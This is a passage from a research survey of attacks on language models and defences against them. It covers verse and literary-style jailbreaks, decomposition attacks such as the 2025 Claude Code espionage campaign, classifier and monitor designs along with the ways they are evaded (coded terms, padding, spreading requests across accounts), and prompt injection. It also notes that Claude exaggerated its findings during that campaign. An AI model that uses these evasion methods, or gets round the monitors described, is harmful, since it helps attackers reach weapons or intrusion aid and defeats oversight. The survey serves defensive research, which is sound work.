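The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. This helped on GSM-IC, and Weights & Biases report that it reduced but did not eliminate errors in the later CatAttack tests. It is less clear how the instruction should apply to a suggested answer, because a user's guess is relevant to the problem even when it is wrong.

Shi and colleagues also found that self-consistency helps. In this method, the model solves the problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. This should work well against distraction if the wrong answers differ from one another, but less well against anchoring, where the wrong answers may all match the hint.

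Further training has had mixed results. In the later CatAttack tests, training on examples with distracting sentences made some models more robust, but new sentences still caused errors, much as KataGo learned to handle known rings and then lost to new ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had more success in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, using generated arithmetic problems with precisely controlled amounts of irrelevant information. Training on strongly distracting examples also improved results on problems unlike those used in training. However, the test problems came from the same artificial benchmark, so they may have differed less from the training examples than problems with newly invented distracting sentences would.

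Yang and colleagues improved results further by having the model explore several possible next steps while a second model scored each one. This search could catch a distraction before it affects the rest of the solution, but it requires more computing, as reasoning models already do. In the Bengali tests, reasoning models coped with distracting details much better than standard models but used about 3,100 tokens per problem instead of about 600. They still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points of accuracy.

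### Does the effect persist in newer models?

Suggested answers still mislead newer reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and measured how often a model switched to the hinted option, whether or not its first answer had been correct. The averages ranged from 20.2 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, both released in 2026. DeepSeek R1, an older model, switched 41.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Qwen3.5-27B. Some of these switches may have been random, since a model can change its answer when asked the same question twice.

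R1's 41.2 per cent is far larger than the 1.5 percentage points that the suggested number added to its error rate in CatAttack. This may be partly because the hints in the newer tests were more direct, each pointing to one of the available options. Question difficulty may also matter. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* proposes that a hint has more influence when the model is unsure, and R1 was rarely unsure about the CatAttack problems. The study also varies who offers the hint, and one model wrote that it "must trust the Dog's intuition".

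The evidence is weaker for irrelevant remarks. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of CatAttack on models released in 2026. The Bengali tests used an older reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and details much more confusing than a fact about cats.

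## Harmful requests written in an unexpected style

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Some are long and elaborate, but changing the style of the request can be enough. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models which refused most harmful requests written in prose often answered them when they were written in verse.

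### The poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues tested 25 models from nine providers with 20 poems they wrote in English and Italian. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulating people and three about AI systems escaping human control. Each poem described a scene in metaphors and ended with an explicit instruction.

DeepSeek-R1 produced a much larger set of poems by rewriting the 1,200 harmful prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 categories, including violent crime, hate and invasion of privacy. It used five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. Every model received each prompt once in prose and once in verse, with no follow-up messages.

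Three AI judges (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. Five people also labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers. The paper reports strong agreement between these people and the judges but gives no figure for it.

The handwritten poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, from none of the 20 against GPT-5 nano to all 20 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the benchmark, the average success rate was 8.08 per cent in prose and 43.07 per cent in verse, with large differences between providers:

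| Provider | Prose | Verse | Verse divided by prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 7.3 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | 3.2 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% | 9.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 2.5 |

"Universal" overstates the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.60 per cent) than to prose (2.27 per cent), and the three GPT-5 models stayed below 7 per cent. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist better because they have more trouble interpreting metaphors. The GPT-5 results fit this pattern, but GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 23.26 per cent of the converted poems, compared with 8.94 per cent for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

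### How reliable are the figures?

According to the paper's abstract, verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, but the introduction puts the maximum at three times. The detailed results support the higher number. The success rate against Qwen3-Max rose from 2.93 to 55.44 per cent, almost 19 times as high, and even the average increase was 5.3 times. Qwen3-Max's ratio is so large partly because it rarely answered the prose versions. DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model had the biggest rise in percentage points, from 8.81 to 76.71 per cent, which is just under nine times as high.

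The 62 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose. It also calls these poems the "Top 20", which may mean the team chose the most effective ones from a larger collection. Other researchers can't check this because the poems are unpublished and the paper prints only a harmless stand-in about baking.

Unsafe answers include practical instructions, but also any "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", so a model could fail without giving any useful information. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The paper acknowledges that AI judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, yet describes its success rates as probably a lower bound. The same judges labelled the answers to prose, so their strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points. However, the true rate of dangerous answers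 could be well below 43 per cent.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a follow-up that critiques the original study and contains no experiments, although its title suggests a test in Portuguese. Queiroz objects to using language models both to write the poems and to judge the answers. In the original study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, helped judge the answers and was one of the 25 models tested. The other two judges were also among the models tested. Queiroz also notes that the study treats verse as a single thing, without varying metre, rhyme or line breaks to see which of them matters.

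### Tests on models from 2026

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), members of the same research group, tested 31 models, most of them newer, with other literary styles. They rewrote AILuminate prompts as cyberpunk stories, bureaucratic documents, fragmented texts, theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. The original prompts succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones about 55 per cent, ranging from 36.83 per cent for the memoirs to 64.68 per cent for the theological debates.

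Models again differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2 per cent of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30.2 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0 per cent. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Galisai and colleagues told their AI judges to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain.

Besides changing the style of a harmful request, each prompt in the benchmark gives the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text, and completing that task amounts to answering the request. The benchmark contains no verse, so it can't show whether newer models handle poems better than the models in the poetry study did. It does show that a literary disguise could still get many models released by spring 2026 to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

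### Why an unusual style might work

Bisconti and colleagues base their explanation on *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. A model learns to read from a very wide range of text, including poetry, but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request written as a poem even though its refusal training included hardly any poems. Wei and colleagues called this *mismatched generalisation*.

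They also described *competing objectives*, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The scholarly tasks in the 2026 benchmark probably do this. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the group behind the poetry study, concedes that both mechanisms are probably at work in poems and in stories.

A simpler possibility is that poems leave out the words that usually trigger a refusal. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, found some evidence for this in one model, Qwen3-14B. It gave unsafe answers to 10.44 per cent of prose prompts and 46.92 per cent of poems. The researchers took 30 pairs of prompts and changed one feature at a time. Adding rhyme to the prose versions produced seven unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the researchers had to replace an explicit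 word with a milder one to make the rhyme. Moving explicit words from the prose into the poems also affected whether the model refused, but swapping neutral words did not.

Sorokoletova and colleagues then looked at the model's attention to different parts of the prompt. A simple classifier using the attention weights could tell verse from prose 98.5 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted whether the answer would be unsafe only about two times in three. The model therefore processes verse differently from prose, but that difference does little to predict when it will refuse.

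Their paper also includes the instructions that DeepSeek-R1 followed when turning AILuminate prompts into verse. The instructions were to disguise the request and ask for practical guidance, so the poems differed from the originals in more than style. If the 2025 study used similar instructions, some of the effect it reported came from the disguise.

A cleaner experiment would test each request in both verse and prose, with explicit and indirect wording for each. If the unfamiliar style matters, poems with explicit wording should still succeed. If the missing words matter, indirect prose should work as well as indirect verse. Researchers could add a literary task to some of the prompts to measure the effect of competing objectives. They could also ask the model to restate each poem in plain language. A model that restates the harmful request correctly but still answers the poem has understood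 the request and failed to refuse, whereas one that can't restate it may not have understood it.

The choice of defence depends on whether each unfamiliar style is a separate gap in a model's training. If it is, teaching the model to refuse harmful poems may do little against harmful folktales.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can instead leave the model as it is and add filters that learn to recognise harmful content in many forms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a system, developed at Anthropic. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on obtaining restricted chemicals.

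A language model without safety training uses the list to write harmful and harmless questions and answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, while keeping the original labels. The filters therefore learn from the same content in many styles. Sharma and colleagues found that more kinds of rewriting generally made the filters more robust.

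An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see text immediately instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype, meaning it invited people to attack it. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

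This prototype was far too strict for everyday use because it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the model took 23.7 per cent more computing to run.

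According to The Decoder, one participant in a public challenge in February 2025 broke through all eight levels within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages in total, but not with one method that worked on every level. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. This probably refers to the public challenge, as the paper reports none from the earlier programme.

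The most successful reports in that earlier programme often relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that these methods mostly exploited the grading, because a long answer can mention many of the expected facts without being very useful. That may be true of padded answers, but a paraphrase that gets the right facts has still got past the filters.

### Reading the answer together with the question

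Attackers can use metaphor to get past filters that check the question and the answer separately. For example, a user can have the model use coded terms, such as food flavourings for chemicals, so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had used such substitutions, along with metaphors and riddles, against Anthropic's earlier design.

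Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the conversation that led to it. Using it on everything made the filters about 50 per cent more expensive to run, so they tried a two-stage version, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

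The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which reads the activations, the numbers that the protected model already calculates as it processes text. If a is the list of activations at one token, the probe's score is

z = w · a + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The extra calculation costs almost nothing. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. It passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, for which the system combined its score with that of a larger classifier, giving them weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

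Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by red-teaming. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
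| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems had too few vulnerabilities to rank them against each other. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities, so finding one or none would not be very surprising. The newer systems together give stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The comparison is still imperfect because the rewards and some of the questions changed between tests.

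No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper does not report whether the same experts attacked the final version. Determined specialists may therefore find jailbreaks that most paid participants miss.

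The fall in refusals is also smaller than the main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. At 0.05 per cent, a service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly refuse at most about 500, since some of the refused messages will be real attacks. The saving in computing is clearer. If the older design still added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent.

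Disguising an answer can also make it less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scattered a request through a longer text and disguised the reply. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. This difference suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which make up one of the 12 categories in the poetry benchmark. A developer who wanted the same protection against fraud or harassment would need a new list of rules, new training data and another round of red-teaming. The line between harmful and harmless is often less clear in those areas, which could lead to more false refusals.

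### Training on harmless prompts that look suspicious

A developer can also train the model itself to handle unusual styles, by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in each style. The harmless requests are needed so that only the content predicts the right response. If every poem in the training data is harmful, the model may learn to use verse as a shortcut for detecting harm, and refuse someone who wants a poem about gardening.

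*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest between two language models. An attacker rewrites 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts, and a defender responds to them. The attacker scores if the defender gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it learns to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious.

The defender's reward has two parts. The first is positive for a safe response and negative for an unsafe one. The second is positive for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and negative for the reverse. If each part is worth plus or minus one point, refusing a harmful request scores 2, and so does safely answering a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request scores 0, because the response is safe but unhelpful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refused everything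 would average 1 point, while one that refused only the harmful requests and safely answered the rest would average 2.

Contests like this can become narrow, as the nine rounds of KataGo training did when every attacker used rings. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this with a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker earns a bonus for attacks that spread its efforts more evenly over the 120 combinations. If H measures how even the spread is, the bonus is

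(H after the attack − H before it) / (largest increase that any single attack could produce)

with a minimum of zero. Near the end of training, the attacker was using 88 per cent of the combinations, compared with 46 per cent for MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus.

Defenders can also lose the ability to handle old attacks, so the system stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on them. If an attack has worked s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of working again is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). Old results gradually count for less because the defender keeps changing, and the system sometimes retests attacks it has little evidence about.

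The table compares two small models before and after this training. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that the training did not include:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to disguised harmful prompts | 70.1% → 6.8% | 65.9% → 11.8% |
| Harmless prompts answered despite looking suspicious | 99.2% → 99.4% | 99.2% → 96.0% |
| Harmless questions answered despite alarming words | 94.0% → 94.0% | 90.8% → 89.4% |
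| Success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% → 42.8% | 59.7% → 22.8% |

The Qwen model became much safer without refusing more harmless requests, while the Llama model refused slightly more of them. Scores on general tests of knowledge changed little. The first row probably overstates the method's benefit, because its test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and the AI judge that scored the answers also supplied the training rewards. When Yu and colleagues tried two other judges, their method still did better than MAGIC.

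The AutoDAN-Turbo results are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, and they show a substantial but partial improvement. None of the main tests used poems, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work against verse or on the most capable models. The training covered only single prompts, and attacks spread over several messages remained a much bigger problem. An attacker who could try ten multi-message strategies per request still got harmful answers from the Qwen model for 79.1 per cent of requests, down from 94.9 per cent.

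## Harmful projects divided into harmless requests

An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that are each harmless on their own, send them separately and combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used one against real targets.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

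In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

The hackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software kept track of the attack and collected the results, so each copy could complete its tasks without information about their purpose.

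Besides dividing the work into smaller tasks, the hackers pretended it was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They may have needed this story because some tasks are harmless only with permission. Checking whether a password works, for example, is routine for a tester hired by the system's owner but a crime for an intruder.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At the peak of the activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the figure as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified the organisations affected. Claude had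 made the hackers' work harder by exaggerating its findings and reporting passwords that did not work.

### What outsiders questioned

Some security specialists doubted that the campaign was as new or as automated as Anthropic suggested. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. He complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders find the same intruders. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. He agreed that building the software was the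 hardest part and that people had done it.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. When a US senator commented on the case, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports.

The link to China was also hard to check. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* reports that Anthropic had not explained how it reached this conclusion, and that the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement. Klein told CyberScoop that the evidence included similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and a working day of nine to six with weekends off. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the group's connection to China as likely.

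In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler asks why models would do for attackers what they refuse to do for everyone else. Dividing the tasks is a plausible explanation, since Claude may have received few requests it would normally refuse. But Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the approach has since spread. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the same way of working in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how well they coordinate AI agents rather than by their technical skill.

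### Why reading one request is not enough

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step. They made requests that a genuine applicant could also make, such as asking for a cover letter or answers to interview questions.

A filter that reads only the request has to treat the fraudster and the genuine applicant alike, so it can block the fraudster's cover letter only by also blocking the genuine applicant's. Training the filter on more examples cannot solve this, because the text does not contain anything that distinguishes them. Classifiers that judge an answer together with its conversation have the same problem when the rest of the project is in other conversations.

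The provider may never receive the harmful part of a project. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that attackers could achieve much more by combining two models than by using either alone. An attacker gives the difficult but harmless subtasks to a well-guarded model and the easy but harmful ones to a weaker, unguarded model.

### How permitted answers leak information

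*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of information. It distinguishes a *security adversary*, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden answer, from an *inferential adversary*, who tries to work out the forbidden answer from permitted ones. A model that never produces a forbidden answer may still help an inferential adversary.

Let q be a forbidden question, a* its correct answer, and h the record of everything the attacker has asked and been told. Before the attack, the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p(a* | q), and afterwards p(a* | h, q). The *impermissible information leakage* is

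p(a* | h, q) · log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ]

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying it by the final probability makes the measure also depend on whether the attacker now has a usable answer. An attacker whose confidence rises from 10 to 90 per cent gains about 1.98 units, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold, but gains only about 0.02 units because the attacker still hardly believes the right answer.

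Suppose a defence ensures that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks or already knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers can then leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, the limit grows with every question.

They also describe a defence that meets such a limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak w, the model gives its real answer with probability ε/w. For example, if w is 0.5 and the operator wants ten questions to leak no more than 0.1 in total, each question may leak 0.01 (ε), so the model can answer only 2 per cent of the time. Legitimate users lose 98 per cent of the model's usefulness on every question the defence covers.

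Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that any defence with such a guarantee limits what legitimate users can learn. The limit is strictest for questions close to the forbidden ones, so a chemist would lose more than a novelist. An operator would also have to know what attackers already believe, so the guarantee is more useful for explaining the problem than for designing a defence. The 2 per cent figure is so low partly because the defence doesn't take earlier questions into account. An operator who keeps a history can reserve refusals for people whose questions, taken together, begin to suggest a harmful project.

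### Tests of decomposition attacks

Glukhov and colleagues had small language models question a larger one about biology and chemistry while a filter checked every question and answer. On the biology questions, one attacking model gained an average of 0.59 units through decomposition and 0.28 through a jailbreak that kept rewording a single prompt. The filter flagged an average of 0.03 of the roughly six exchanges in each decomposition attack, and 0.13 in each jailbreak. Decomposition leaked more in all four of the team's comparisons, although chance could explain one of the differences.

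Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues object that leading models answer questions from this collection when asked directly, so an attacker would have no reason to split them into smaller requests. They wrote new biology questions and kept only those that well-guarded models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that strong models without such safeguards answered the same way. Fifty questions, about 1 per cent of the candidates, passed every test.

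GPT-5 answered only 1.3 per cent of these questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused to answer. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent. A weak model got 50.6 per cent right by dividing each question, putting the parts to GPT-5 and combining the answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks did better than decomposition. Attackers may therefore use decomposition more often as models get better at refusing.

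### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that keeps a history can combine many small signs of misuse. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each request of a certain kind is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. The odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 9,999 and double with every such request. After n independent requests they are

odds = 2ⁿ / 9,999

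and the probability is odds / (1 + odds):

| Requests of this kind | Probability that the user is an attacker | Legitimate users per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 312 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 10 |
| 14 | 62% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose a service has a million users, including 100 attackers who each send ten of these requests. An attacker is 1,024 times as likely as a legitimate user to send ten, so about one legitimate user in 1,024, or 976 people, will also do so. A monitor that flags everyone with ten requests catches all 100 attackers with a false positive rate of only about 0.1 per cent, but about ten in every eleven people it flags are innocent. Banning everyone flagged would be unfair, but 1,076 accounts may be few enough for staff to check. If the monitor flagged people after one request, it would flag about half a million innocent users.

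These figures depend on the requests being independent. A security tester may send ten suspicious requests in an afternoon because they all belong to one legitimate job. After the first, the other nine add little evidence, so multiplying by two each time greatly overstates the risk.

An attacker can also undo the pooling by opening ten accounts and sending one request from each. The monitor then treats the accounts as ten separate users, each with a probability of about 0.02 per cent of being an attacker. If every attacker did this, about one account in 1,000 would belong to an attacker and the probability would rise to 0.2 per cent, still far too low to justify action. To combine the evidence again, the monitor has to identify which accounts belong to the same user.

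### Monitors that read more than one request

Researchers have tested monitors that see different amounts of history. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studied single conversations with an AI agent, based on divided tasks that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It compared a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message with one that, like Chen and colleagues' monitor, read the whole conversation so far. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026; unrelated to the 2017 image defence *MagNet*) combined evidence from all of a user's conversations, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues combined evidence from a user's requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) looked for related requests from different accounts.

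| Study | Measure | Narrow view | Wider history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues | Chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one | 71% | 86% |
| Pramod and colleagues | Attacks detected at a 10% false positive rate | 78.4% | 95.6% |
| Isak and Dressman | Attacks detected | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Attacks detected at a 1.47% false positive rate | 55% | 65.8% |

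Monitors did better with more history in every study, but in Pramod and colleagues' test they also did surprisingly well when they saw only one message at a time. The agents in that test carried out the tasks, and many took a clearly harmful step well before the end, which a monitor could recognise from a single message. The biology questions were harder to recognise as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, had only a 60 per cent chance of ranking a harmful subquestion above a harmless one, where guessing would score 50. Training it on similar attacks raised this to 76 per cent. On jailbreak prompts, the same filter scored 71 per cent before training and 89 per cent afterwards.

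### Padding, timing and false alarms

Attackers can pad their history with harmless requests, much as spammers pad their emails. If a monitor reads only the most recent requests, it misses the revealing ones once enough harmless ones follow them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they were. Heavy padding still caused many more false alarms.

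Isak and Dressman's monitor uses lists of the components that particular harmful projects require. A language model checks which components each conversation has supplied and adds them to the user's record. The monitor flags the user when the record covers a large enough share of any project. Harmless conversations cannot remove anything from the record, an advantage the monitor shares with the monotonic malware classifiers. But experts have to list the components in advance, so the monitor will miss projects that nobody has thought of. The study tested it on only two projects.

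Pramod and colleagues also measured how often an alarm was well timed, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project. The monitor that detected 95.6 per cent of attacks gave a well-timed alarm in only 16.6 per cent of cases, and the highest rate for any monitor was 49.5 per cent. Most of the other alarms came too early. An early alarm can still prevent harm, but it may mean that the monitor is reacting to a worrying subject rather than to anything the agent has done. When the agent refused to take the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of the conversations.

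False alarms would be a much bigger problem in real use, where attackers are rare. If half of the test cases were attacks, Isak and Dressman's results imply a false positive rate of about 3.6 per cent. In the service with a million users, their monitor would catch 75 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flag about 35,700 other people. Pramod and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 10 per cent, which would be even less practical. Monitors like these could help to decide which accounts to review, but they are not accurate enough to ban people automatically.

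### Linking accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack that spread cybersecurity tasks across separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught this attack only about 20 per cent of the time, but caught nearly all attacks that stayed in one conversation.

Their defence gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. This works because requests from the same project tend to be similar even when they come from different accounts.

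The benefit shrinks as legitimate traffic grows. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor detected between 81.1 and 87.2 per cent of attacks at false positive rates of 2.35 to 3.09 per cent. With a hundred, it detected 65.8 per cent at a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent. A real service would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing the vocabulary of related requests could scatter them over several groups and delay an alarm, so the team made the monitor compare each request with more than one group. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under new accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete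 part of a task.

Providers could also make new accounts harder to get. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger checks on identity or payment, like those banks carry out. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, but they did not test this.

### Computing cost and privacy

These monitors can run without much extra computation. The one from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues stores a few requests per user and makes one extra call to a language model. On a large service, comparing each new request with every earlier one would be too slow, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compare it with a summary of each group. Their system sends only a few requests on to the language model, and about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no added delay.

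Privacy is a more serious objection. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that false alarms can interrupt innocent people or send their conversations to human reviewers. This would probably happen most often to people whose work involves suspicious-looking subjects, such as security testers. A monitor that links accounts can also draw someone into an investigation because a stranger asked similar questions.

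How much data a provider has to keep depends on the system's design. Isak and Dressman's method needs only a list of components after processing a conversation, whereas the other two history-keeping systems store the most suspicious requests themselves, which may also be the most private. Deleting data sooner would protect users better but help attackers who work slowly. Identity checks involve a similar trade-off, making it harder to spread a project over many accounts but also taking anonymity away from everyone else.

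## Instructions to AI agents in ordinary emails, web pages and signs

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that an AI agent reads, so the victim is usually the agent's user.

### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. The software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the messages, and the model generates its response from the combined text. If one message contains a request to forward the user's invoices to an outside address, the model may treat that request as the user's own. The software can label where each message begins and ends, but the labels are also text, and a model that has learned to use them can still fail to do so.

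The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written website runs them. Websites can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that language models have no reliable equivalent of this separation.

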